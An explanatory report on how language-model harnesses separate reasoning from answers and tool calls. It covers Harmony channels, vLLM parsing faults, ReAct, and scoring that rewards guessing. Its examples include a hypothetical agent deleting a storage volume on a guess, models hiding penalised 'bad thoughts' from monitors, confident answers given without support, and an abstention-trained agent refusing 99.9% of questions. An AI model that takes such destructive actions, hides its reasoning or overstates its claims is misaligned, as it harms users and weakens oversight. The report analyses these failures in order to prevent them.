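# Separating reasoning from action in deployed language models

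## The difference between a guess, a statement and an action

Large language models are computer programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. People use them to answer questions, write software and operate other computer systems. Much of what they generate along the way is too tentative to rely on, such as first ideas, possible explanations and plans they soon drop. They also generate answers that people believe, records that other programs process and commands that machines carry out. The same process generates all of this as text. Separating reasoning from action means building the system around the model so that a tentative idea does not become an answer or a command without good grounds.

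### From a request to a result

The model is only one part of what a user deals with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The model generates text, and the rest of the system determines whether that text does anything.

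*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming assistant that runs on the user's computer. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The software first assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder it is working in. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text.

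A model often first returns a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is text it writes before its answer or action. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it. A model without a reasoning trace immediately answers "sugar cube" and then writes a justification for it. A model with one tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, finds that two of them fit badly, and answers "coffee bean".

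After its reasoning, the model may generate a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the function is the computer's command line and the argument is `cat README.md`, an instruction to display the file. The harness runs this command, not the model. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, reads its output and runs its tool calls ("scaffolding" means much the same thing). It then adds the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model generates a message to the user instead.

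An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results through a harness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that also make plans and work with little or no human oversight, but only the loop of actions and results matters here.

The file's contents are an observation, meaning information about the world from a source other than the model's own generation. A model could probably produce a decent imitation of the README without opening it, but the imitation would not be an observation even if it matched the file. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that this is true however good the model is, because a language model produces propositions, and better propositions do not add to what anyone has observed.

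### The volume that nobody seems to read

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud storage costs. The agent lists the company's disk volumes, which are blocks of rented storage that work like hard drives, and finds one with no recent reads. It guesses that the volume is unused.

An agent can sensibly guess that a volume unread for months is unused, but the volume may hold a backup that staff open only after something breaks, or files that an auditor wants once a year. The agent could note the guess in its reasoning trace and look for the volume's owner, tell the user that the volume is unused, or delete the volume. The evidence is identical in all three cases, and the preceding sentence in the trace may be identical too.

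While a guess is only in the model's reasoning trace, it is a candidate, meaning content that the model has generated but that nobody relies on yet and nothing has executed. Hypotheses, drafts and proposed actions are all candidates. A candidate becomes a committed output when the system shows it to a user as an answer, passes it to another program as input, or executes it. The point at which this happens is the output boundary.

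The last term comes from Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, who applied it to factual question answering. It also applies fairly well to actions. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* proposes a similar idea for business software, recommending a move from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act". That version leaves out plain statements, though, and a false report about the volume can also lead to its loss if the user believes the report and presses delete. A working agent crosses the boundary every time a tool call runs, so it may have acted hundreds of times before the user reads any of its output.

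Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, put the separation into mathematics. Write *s* for the state of the outside world (databases, files, servers), *a* for an external action and *z* for a piece of reasoning. An action moves the world to a new state *s′* with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *a*). For reasoning they set

T(*s′* | *s*, *z*) = δ(*s′* − *s*),

where δ puts all the probability on the world staying exactly as it was. Thinking costs time and tokens and changes nothing outside.

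This model of an agent stipulates that reasoning does not change the world, which is true of a real system only if nothing downstream executes or publishes the reasoning. The agent first draws its reasoning *z* from a distribution that depends on its memory *m*, then draws its action *a* from a distribution π(*a* | *m*, *z*) that depends on both. So a guess does not change the world directly, but it changes how likely the agent is to take each action next. Cao and colleagues note that a single language model can generate both the reasoning and the action, with the harness enforcing the order.

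### Three kinds of commitment

The most familiar commitment is a statement that a person relies on. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the words someone utters, the act of asserting them, and their effect on the listener. When a model with no access to a calendar outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM", the words have the form of an assertion, and the effect is that someone arrives at that time. For DeVilling, it is enough that the output works as a claim to know, even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. The person who receives the statement may still check it before acting.

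Data that another program reads gets no such pause. In Cao and colleagues' example, an agent reviews code and writes "The code looks fine to me!", but the program that receives the review can't use this because it requires named fields of fixed types. Their harness therefore compares the output with a schema, a formal description of those fields, and corrects or regenerates whatever doesn't match before passing it on. This guarantees only the form of the data. A record that marks the disk volume as "unused" fits the schema whether or not anyone uses the volume. The conversion can even make things worse, because a field that accepts only "used" or "unused" drops any "probably" that was in the original sentence.

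Some commands change state, such as deleting the volume. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction are irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action, sending a message to an outside recipient, shows that the categories overlap, because the same output is a command to the mail server and a statement to whoever opens the message. Some commands change nothing, such as looking up the volume's owner. The lookup is still a committed output, since the harness executes it, but it only returns an observation. It is usually the best thing for an agent with a weak guess to commit to.

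These differences may not be visible in the text. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guide from a software security organisation, describes an application that lets people query a database by chatting. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the model writes one. Displaying the query in a chat window leaves the database unchanged, but if the application passes it to the database without checking it, the tables are deleted. Similarly, a web browser may run JavaScript in a model's reply instead of displaying it.

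Ordinary prose can do this too. GitHub's *IssueOps*, a guide to automating work on the code-hosting site, sets up a discussion thread in which a comment beginning with ".approve" starts a program that adds someone to a team. GitHub also offers AI workflows that reply to new threads with automated comments. Such a comment is normally a statement to whoever reads the thread. In a project with the approval rule, its first word could make it a command. The guide guards against this by requiring that an administrator write the approval, so a great deal would then hang on which account the AI posted from. Reading a piece of text is not enough to tell whether it is an action. One has to know what consumes it. (Harnesses do mark different parts of the model's output for different destinations, but those marks are instructions to the harness and have no force of their own.)

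### Justified and true are different things

Deleting the volume might turn out to be harmless if nobody needed it, but it would still have been a bad decision. Explaining why requires distinguishing whether the evidence supported a belief from whether the belief was true.

Warrant is the support that a claim or action has from observations and valid inference, whether or not it turns out to be right. The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who tosses a coin and, for no reason, feels sure it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but it was a lucky guess without justification.

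A belief can also be justified but false, a premise Gettier (1963) starts from in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* In one of the paper's examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered Smith a lift in one. But Jones no longer owns a Ford, and the car is a rental. Gettier goes on to show that even a justified, true belief can fall short of knowledge, but we don't have to solve that problem to ask whether an agent had enough support for what it did.

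With two independent questions there are four combinations. Here they are for an agent that reports the volume as unused:

| | The volume is unused | Somebody needs the volume |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | The agent finds a current note from the owner that retires the volume, and the note is accurate. | The agent finds the same note, but a colleague put the volume back to work an hour ago and told nobody. |
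| **Unjustified** | The agent knows only that there are no recent reads, and happens to be right. | The agent knows only that there are no recent reads, and the volume holds the files for the yearly audit. |

An unjustified output is a committed output whose warrant is too weak for the way the system states or uses it. Both entries in the bottom row qualify. The same evidence can justify one wording but not another. DeVilling imagines a model that is 60% confident about the steam engine and answers, with no qualification, that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. Adding "probably" would have made the answer justified. Likewise, the evidence is strong enough to tell the user that "this volume has no recent reads, so it may be unused."

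An action can also succeed by luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a model that recommended restructuring some code so that the processor would handle several numbers at once. Its stated reason was that this would reduce cache misses, the delays that occur when data is not in the processor's fast memory. The code did run faster, but not for that reason. Anyone who judged the recommendation by its result would have trusted a wrong explanation.

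What counts as warrant is less settled than the table suggests. Some philosophers hold that justification depends entirely on the evidence a person has. Others, the reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The disagreement has practical consequences for language models. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France usually does so without looking anything up, and Hintsanen would class the answer as "prior-only", meaning that it comes from learned patterns with no evidence in the current context. Yet it seems perverse to call the answer unjustified. The sensible reply is probably that people can observe the model's record on similar questions, and a good record supports the next answer. There is no such record for the model's guesses about one company's disk volumes.

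The usual word for bad output, "hallucination", blurs these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues define it as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual. Under this definition the fault lies mainly in the content, so an honest report based on an out-of-date note counts as a hallucination, while a report that is correct by luck mostly does not, unless "misleading" is read broadly. Hintsanen uses the same word for claims that the evidence does not support. In one of Hintsanen's tests, three older OpenAI models received 100 questions with no accompanying evidence, and every answer counted as a hallucination, right or wrong. When they were not instructed to abstain if they lacked support, all three models answered every question and so had a hallucination rate of 100%. Some of those answers were presumably correct, so the figure measures how often the models gave unjustified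 answers rather than how often they were wrong.

There is a practical reason to care more about warrant than about truth at the output boundary. When the agent is about to delete the volume, nobody involved knows for certain whether someone needs it, but a check can test whether the agent has found an owner, a retirement note or anything else beyond a lack of reads.

### The claim to test

Hintsanen argues that the failure occurs when the system around a language model lets weakly supported content serve as an answer, not when the model generates unsupported content. Applying this to data and commands gives a more general thesis, that generating weakly supported hypotheses is necessary and does no harm until the system treats them as answers, data or commands without enough support.

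A model needs to be able to consider ideas it hasn't confirmed. An agent that couldn't consider that a storage volume might be unused would never look for its owner, and the model that solved the riddle had to try "pencil" and "candle" before it found the answer.

The claim that a guess is harmless is harder to defend. The action in Cao and colleagues' formula depends on the reasoning, so a guess can steer an agent without the agent reporting it to anyone. Suppose the agent writes "unused" about a volume in its trace, moves on to other volumes, and much later generates a delete command because of that word. The thesis still holds if something at the point of deletion can trace the word back to only a lack of reads. If by then neither the model nor whatever checks its commands can distinguish the guess from a finding, the harm began inside the reasoning, before anything crossed the boundary.

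## How one stream of text is sorted into reasoning, statements and commands

When an agent guesses that a volume is unused, reports this to the user and then deletes the volume, the model generates the guess, the report and the delete command as one stream of tokens. The software around the model uses markers, which the model also generates, to split the stream and route each piece. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling", meaning that the markers travel in the same stream as the content. The model was trained on many examples of tool calls in a particular format. When it produces that format, the software recognises it and runs the call.

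OpenAI has published the exact markers for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. Anthropic has not published them for its Claude models. The gpt-oss models are old by now, but they show the whole mechanism.

### Markers, channels and recipients

In the format OpenAI (2025) calls Harmony, the stream is a series of messages, each with a header and content. One marker opens each message, another separates its header from its content, and a third closes it. Each marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary, so the parser, the software that splits the stream, can find it without interpreting the surrounding text.

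The header gives the role of the message's author and, if the author is the model, one of three channels. The analysis channel is for reasoning, and the final channel is for answers to the user. The commentary channel is mostly for calls to functions that the developer has supplied. A tool call also names the recipient tool and can specify the type of data that follows.

Two more markers end the generation. One means the answer is complete, and the other means the model has written a tool call for the harness to run.

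Here is an invented run of the storage example, after the parser has split it:

| Channel | Recipient | Content | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| analysis | none | vol-7 has no reads since April. Probably unused. Who owns it? | Hides it from the user, keeps it in the prompt |
| commentary | none | One volume has had no recent reads. I'll look up its owner. | Shows it to the user |
| commentary | `get_volume_owner` | `{"volume": "vol-7"}` | Runs the function |
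| commentary | the model | `{"owner": "audit team"}` | Writes this message itself, from the function's result |
| analysis | none | Audit team. It could hold the files for the yearly audit. | Hides it from the user, keeps it in the prompt |
| final | none | vol-7 looks idle, but the audit team owns it. Ask them before deleting it. | Shows it to the user and stops |

OpenAI calls the second message a preamble, a notice to the user about upcoming tool calls. It is on the same channel as the function call below it, so the parser must check the recipient as well as the channel to tell a statement from a command.

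If the model had called `delete_volume` instead of `get_volume_owner`, the channel, the data type and the closing marker would have been the same. Harmony doesn't distinguish a lookup from a deletion, so the harness has to provide any extra safeguards for deletions.

The format also doesn't enforce its own rules. The instruction that function calls must go to the commentary channel is a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI trained the model to follow it, and it usually does. Developers can guarantee the form of a call with constrained decoding, which Ronacher describes. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break a given grammar. It can use Harmony's data-type marker to find where the arguments begin.

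### Tools inside the chain of thought

Developers are supposed to hide the analysis channel from users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain harmful content and may reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that also blocks harmful content. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the raw reasoning can also contain hallucinations because OpenAI put no direct training pressure on it. OpenAI made that choice because earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave.

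The model can take actions in the middle of its private reasoning. According to the same guidance from OpenAI, "tool calls can be performed as part of the CoT" (the chain of thought). With the developer's functions, reasoning and calls alternate, as in the table. The model normally calls the two tools that OpenAI built into its training, a web browser and a Python interpreter, on the analysis channel itself, though occasionally it calls them on commentary.

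The prompt includes a standard description of the Python tool. According to this description, the model should use the tool for code in its chain of thought, and the user will not see that code. The code runs in a session that keeps state from earlier steps, and it can save files to a drive. A browser search sends a query to an outside service.

Cao and colleagues' equation, in which reasoning leaves the world exactly as it was, therefore holds for analysis messages that have no recipient, but not for the analysis channel as a whole. If a developer gave the Python tool access to the company's storage account, the model could delete vol-7 through the analysis channel, which the user never sees. A sensible developer would prevent this by isolating the interpreter, since the channel's name offers no protection. A gate that inspected only commentary and final messages would miss the deletion.

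### When the software drops earlier reasoning

The model sees its earlier reasoning only if the software puts it back into the prompt. Under OpenAI's rules for gpt-oss, if the model's last turn ended with a final message, the software should drop the analysis messages that led up to it but can keep function calls. If the turn ended with a tool call, the model is still partway through its reasoning, so the software should keep every analysis message since the previous final message. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, does this in its *harmony utils* code by finding the latest final message and removing the analysis messages before it.

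If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls before answering, an early note in its reasoning that something is "probably unused" stays in the prompt throughout. Once the agent answers, the reasoning is removed but the answer stays. If the answer left out "probably", the next turn starts from a stronger claim than the agent had grounds for, and the note that would have shown this is gone.

Anthropic's interface gives developers a response already sorted into thinking blocks, text blocks and tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recent Claude models keep the thinking blocks from all earlier turns by default, whereas older ones keep only those from the current turn. While a tool call is pending, developers must send the blocks back complete and unmodified. Each block carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers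 use to verify that Claude wrote the block.

Claude can also reason between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks for the total revenue from 150 sales at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue. Without interleaving, Claude reasons once at the start, then calls a calculator and a database and answers. With interleaving, it also reasons after each result, and works out that $7,500 is 44% above the average of $5,200 before it writes the answer. Tool calls and thinking are in separate blocks, so this format has no direct counterpart to Harmony's calls on the analysis channel.

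Some Claude models write short progress updates for the person watching the agent, and these also come back as thinking blocks. A developer who hides all thinking blocks, assuming they are private, would therefore hide messages meant for the user. Under one display setting, the developer receives summaries of both the private reasoning and the updates and cannot tell them apart. A newer setting, still in beta, empties the reasoning blocks, so any thinking block with text must be an update.

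### Parsing faults

vLLM made roughly that mistake with gpt-oss. In January 2026 the developer thepushkarp (2026), in *Fix Harmony preamble visibility in Responses API*, submitted a correction as pull request 32114 on GitHub, and the project merged it on 25 February. Through one of vLLM's interfaces, a preamble such as "I'll search for the weather in SF." came back as reasoning, so the user never saw it. When vLLM streamed its output piece by piece, it dropped the preamble altogether. And when the developer had supplied no functions, vLLM left commentary off the list of channels in the prompt, so the model couldn't write preambles in the first place.

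Another vLLM interface had the opposite fault. It displayed everything outside the analysis channel, including the arguments of tool calls, so `{"query": "weather in SF"}` appeared in the visible reply. After the fix, the streaming code in vLLM's *stream harmony* shows a commentary message only if it has no recipient.

Losing the preamble to a weather search is harmless, but if the preamble had been "I'll delete vol-7 now", the user would have had no warning before the command ran.

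Commands can also end up as text in a reply to the user. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that when developers switch thinking off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its reply. The call never runs, but the turn ends normally, and the text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. Anthropic mainly advises leaving thinking on and lowering the effort setting to save money.

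Some faults come from software that processes text without checking its content. By default, vLLM strips marker tokens from a model's output before the parsers run. vLLM's *muse glimmer reasoning parser* overrides this default for one model, because without the markers the reasoning would merge into the visible answer. The *Dynamo v1.3.0* release notes, for NVIDIA's own model-serving program, list separate parsers for several model families and a mechanism that hides raw tool-call markup from users. The same release recovers tool calls that are cut off before the end, so the harness may run a command that the model had not finished writing.

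Harnesses also differ in what they accept as a command. Ronacher found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to file edits in Pi, a programming harness. The edits themselves were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls and asked the model to try again. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, and constrained decoding eliminated the failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, silently removes unknown fields instead of rejecting the call. Ronacher suspects that the models learned to add fields by training in a harness that tolerates them, though only Anthropic could confirm this.

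Removing an unknown field is mostly harmless when the field is nonsense, but it can cause damage when the agent meant the field to limit the command. If the storage agent adds `"dry_run": true` to a delete command to test it without deleting anything, and the function has no such option, a harness that discards unknown fields would delete the volume. Pi's approach would return an error instead.

Converting between formats can lose labels. For its newer hosted models, OpenAI labels each message as commentary or a final answer, and warns that omitting the label from later requests can degrade performance. OpenRouter's *GPT-5.4 Migration Guide* points out that Chat Completions, an older interface that many programs still use, has no place for the label because each reply can hold only one message.

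*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) presents a harness that avoids conversion by reading Harmony directly. It rejects a message with no channel, a response with two final answers, a response with both a tool call and a final answer, and a call to an unknown tool, then gives the model up to ten retries. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with the 60.7% OpenAI had published. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which used a generic harness, the larger gpt-oss-120b solved only 26%, compared with a published 62.4%.

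Mavrin attributes the gap to the harness, which seems right. But Mavrin changed the format and also supplied the tools that the model had apparently learned to use in training, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from the format. In the leaderboard's logs, gpt-oss-120b had made 860 well-formed calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that nobody had defined.

### Writing the action and reasoning about it

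A command can be parsed correctly and still be the wrong one. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the form in which a model gives its decision affects the decision's quality. They used a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters. It receives a company policy, a list of tools, facts about the session and a customer's request, and must choose one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, call one tool, call several, pass the case to a human, or refuse.

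Han and colleagues compared three interfaces for choosing an action. In the first, the model writes a JSON object (structured text with named fields) that names the action. In the second, each of the seven actions corresponds to a single token, and the software picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the third, a small trained add-on reads the model's internal state and scores the actions directly. Whether the model reasons beforehand is a separate choice. People call both the reasoning and the writing of the action "generation", and Han and colleagues admit that confusing the two nearly led them to the wrong conclusion twice.

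On 2,800 items under familiar policies, the model scored 93.46% when it reasoned and then wrote JSON, and 94.14% when it skipped the reasoning and gave a single token. Reasoning and writing JSON took a median of 542 tokens and 8.89 seconds, compared with 85 milliseconds for the single token. Restarting the same model changed 3.00% of its decisions with the first method and 0.29% with the second. Because the methods differ in both reasoning and format, this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

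The researchers built a 300-item test for unfamiliar policies. A program computed the correct action from a set of hidden facts, and language models that were not given the answer wrote the facts up as a scenario. Some items came in pairs that differed in one relevant condition. In one pair, a customer asks about the status of an insurance claim. The right action is to answer if the session notes give the current status, and to look it up if they don't.

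At first JSON seemed far better than the single token, by 85.3% to 70.7%, with the add-on at 74.6%. But only the JSON version had been reasoning. Running all four combinations gave a different picture:

| Correct actions, unfamiliar policies | JSON object | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| **With reasoning** | 85.3% | 88.0% |

Reasoning added 14.7 points with JSON and 17.3 with the single token. Without reasoning, the format made no measurable difference, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points in favour of JSON to 4.0 in favour of the single token. When other models rewrote the scenarios, the estimate moved to 4.8 points in favour of JSON, but the interval still included zero, so JSON may have a modest advantage. In the bottom row, most of the small gap comes from nine JSON replies that the software could not parse.

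The bottom row has a worse problem, which is that the model reasoned under different instructions in the two columns. Han and colleagues tried to fix this by generating the reasoning once and changing only the output format afterwards. It didn't work. A model told to finish with a single action name reasoned for a median of 280 tokens, and one given no output instruction reasoned for 964. After the longer reasoning, the single-token method failed on 291 of the 300 items, because none of the seven action tokens was among the model's twenty most probable. In a second attempt they froze the reasoning and, as a test of the method, planted a wrong conclusion at the end. The single-token choice followed the planted conclusion only 10.3% of the time and the JSON choice 50.0%, far short of the 90% they had required, so they discarded the experiment. (Whether written reasoning determines the action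 at all is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

The table covers one model and invented policies, with a single run per cell. Still, the top row gives little reason to think that putting a decision into a formal structure improves it.

### What a label adds

A model produces the same "call a tool" token whether or not it has reasoned first, and the program that receives the token runs the tool either way. The model's decisions were right 88.0% of the time when it reasoned first and 70.7% of the time when it did not.

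The final channel is no better as a sign of quality, because in Harmony wrong answers appear there just as right ones do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the model answered 91.4% incorrectly.

A message's channel label is some guide to whether the message is fit to show, because OpenAI trained the models to stricter standards about harmful content on the final channel than on the analysis channel. The header of a tool result is a more useful label. The harness writes it, so it is good evidence that the content came from a tool rather than from the model.

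The model writes all the other labels in the storage example. When it marks "vol-7 is unused" as final, it generates another token that sends the sentence to the user but adds no evidence for it. Harmony's closest equivalent to an evidence field is the browser tool's citation format, which lets the model cite particular lines of a web page. But the model writes the citations too, so someone still has to open the page and check that those lines support the claim.

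## Why systems run reasoning and action together, and what splitting them costs

An agent that suspects vol-7 is unused can't learn who owns it by reasoning alone; it has to call a tool. This is the best reason to let a model act while it is still reasoning. Two weaker reasons are that common ways of training and testing models reward them for turning guesses into answers, and that one model with one context is usually cheaper and faster than several.

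### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that most agents still follow in some form. The model alternates between writing thoughts and taking actions, and each action returns an observation. The paper expands the set of available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible language. A thought is an action chosen from L. As in Cao and colleagues' equation, it leaves the outside world unchanged, but it joins the context from which the model chooses its next step.

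They tested the loop on PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. The prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. In one test, HotpotQA, the model answers questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In the other, FEVER, it judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or has too little information to do either.

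| Method | HotpotQA, % correct | FEVER, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning, no tools | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Tools, no written reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Reasoning, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, falling back on the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct did better than reasoning without tools on FEVER and slightly worse on HotpotQA. To find out why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, 50 successes and 50 failures from each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools. ReAct's reasoning errors included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches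 that returned nothing useful.

Of the correct answers from reasoning alone, 14% rested on an invented fact or step, compared with 6% for ReAct. These answers were unjustified but happened to be true, so they counted as successes in the accuracy score.

The best methods switched between ReAct and a majority vote over several attempts at reasoning without tools. One started with ReAct and fell back on the vote if the model had no answer after a set number of steps. The other started with the vote and turned to Wikipedia only if fewer than half of the attempts agreed. The second rule is sensible because the agent looks things up only when its own guesses are uncertain.

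Reasoning also helped the model act. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, ReAct completed 71% of tasks with its best prompt, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. Without thoughts, the model failed to break goals into steps or lost track of where things were. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, still well below the 59.6% of expert humans.

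ReAct was a prompting method, and its loop remained in use after training replaced the prompts. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this change. From 2023, developers increasingly trained models on examples of tool use, because long prompts were slow and the results brittle. Since 2024 they have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward based on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Yao and colleagues had already seen signs that training could work better than prompting. On two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four methods when they only prompted the model, and the best after they trained it on 3,000 successful examples.

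So a total separation, in which the model finishes reasoning before it acts, would cut it off from the evidence it needs. Alternating between reasoning and action lets an agent gather that evidence but doesn't ensure that it will. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) suggests that a likely cause of failure is "overconfident commitment", in which agents choose one action at a time, without a complete plan, based on beliefs about the world that they rarely check. Some of the test tasks had no solution, and even the two models best at recognizing this failed to do so in most cases.

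### Training that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-weight model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace this behaviour to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can know one only if the text contained it. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by using the model as a judge of whether a statement is valid. It accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements. Then

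error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

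Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to do so because developers optimise for tests that give no credit for abstaining. Suppose a model can answer 10 of a test's 20 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on the others, it scores 10. If it guesses, it gets three more right and seven wrong on average, which raises its score to 13 because the test doesn't penalise wrong answers.

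Deducting a point for each wrong answer reverses the result, because guessing now earns 10 + 3 − 7 = 6. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns

*p* − L(1 − *p*)

on average, which is positive only when *p* is above L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than 50% sure, the penalty has to be 1. For 75% it has to be 3, and for 90% it has to be 9.

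The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may score an admission below a fair answer that contains factual errors. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs and gives zero to both a wrong fix and an honest report of failure. The incentive to guess therefore applies to code that somebody may run as well as to trivia. Adding a search tool doesn't remove it, since guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing. A test for storage agents that counted only the space they correctly freed would reward deleting vol-7 on a guess.

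*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, it would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the researchers told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

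The argument is limited because developers can resist leaderboard pressure, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though the model's habit of abstaining lowered its score. Neither version of the paper measures how much hallucination is due to leaderboards.

### Changing the scoring

The 2026 version proposes "open rubrics", which state the scoring rules in the question itself. To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a fix for hallucination, the researchers tried a simple fix on four leading models of the time. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

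Each cell below gives the score without the fix, then with it. The first column shows ordinary accuracy, with no rules in the question. In the second, the question includes the rules, and a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Accuracy, rules unstated | Net score, rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
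| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the fix for every model based on the first column but adopt it for every model based on the second. Stating the rules helped even without the fix. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty wasn't stated and 0.18 when it was. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

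The researchers acknowledge that open rubrics have a weakness, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The right penalty also depends on the use. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes from a lecture by Kalai, that a wrong birthday may not matter at all, but could be harmful in a hospital that uses birthdays to match patients with treatments.

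### Teaching a model to abstain

Other researchers have put abstention into the training reward, and this has turned out to be harder than the arithmetic suggests.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When they added a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and trained from scratch, the agent refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. *KARL* (2026) explains how a similar collapse happens when wrong answers lose a point. The usual training method samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the method reinforces abstaining. Once the model always abstains, every response in a group scores the same and the model stops learning.

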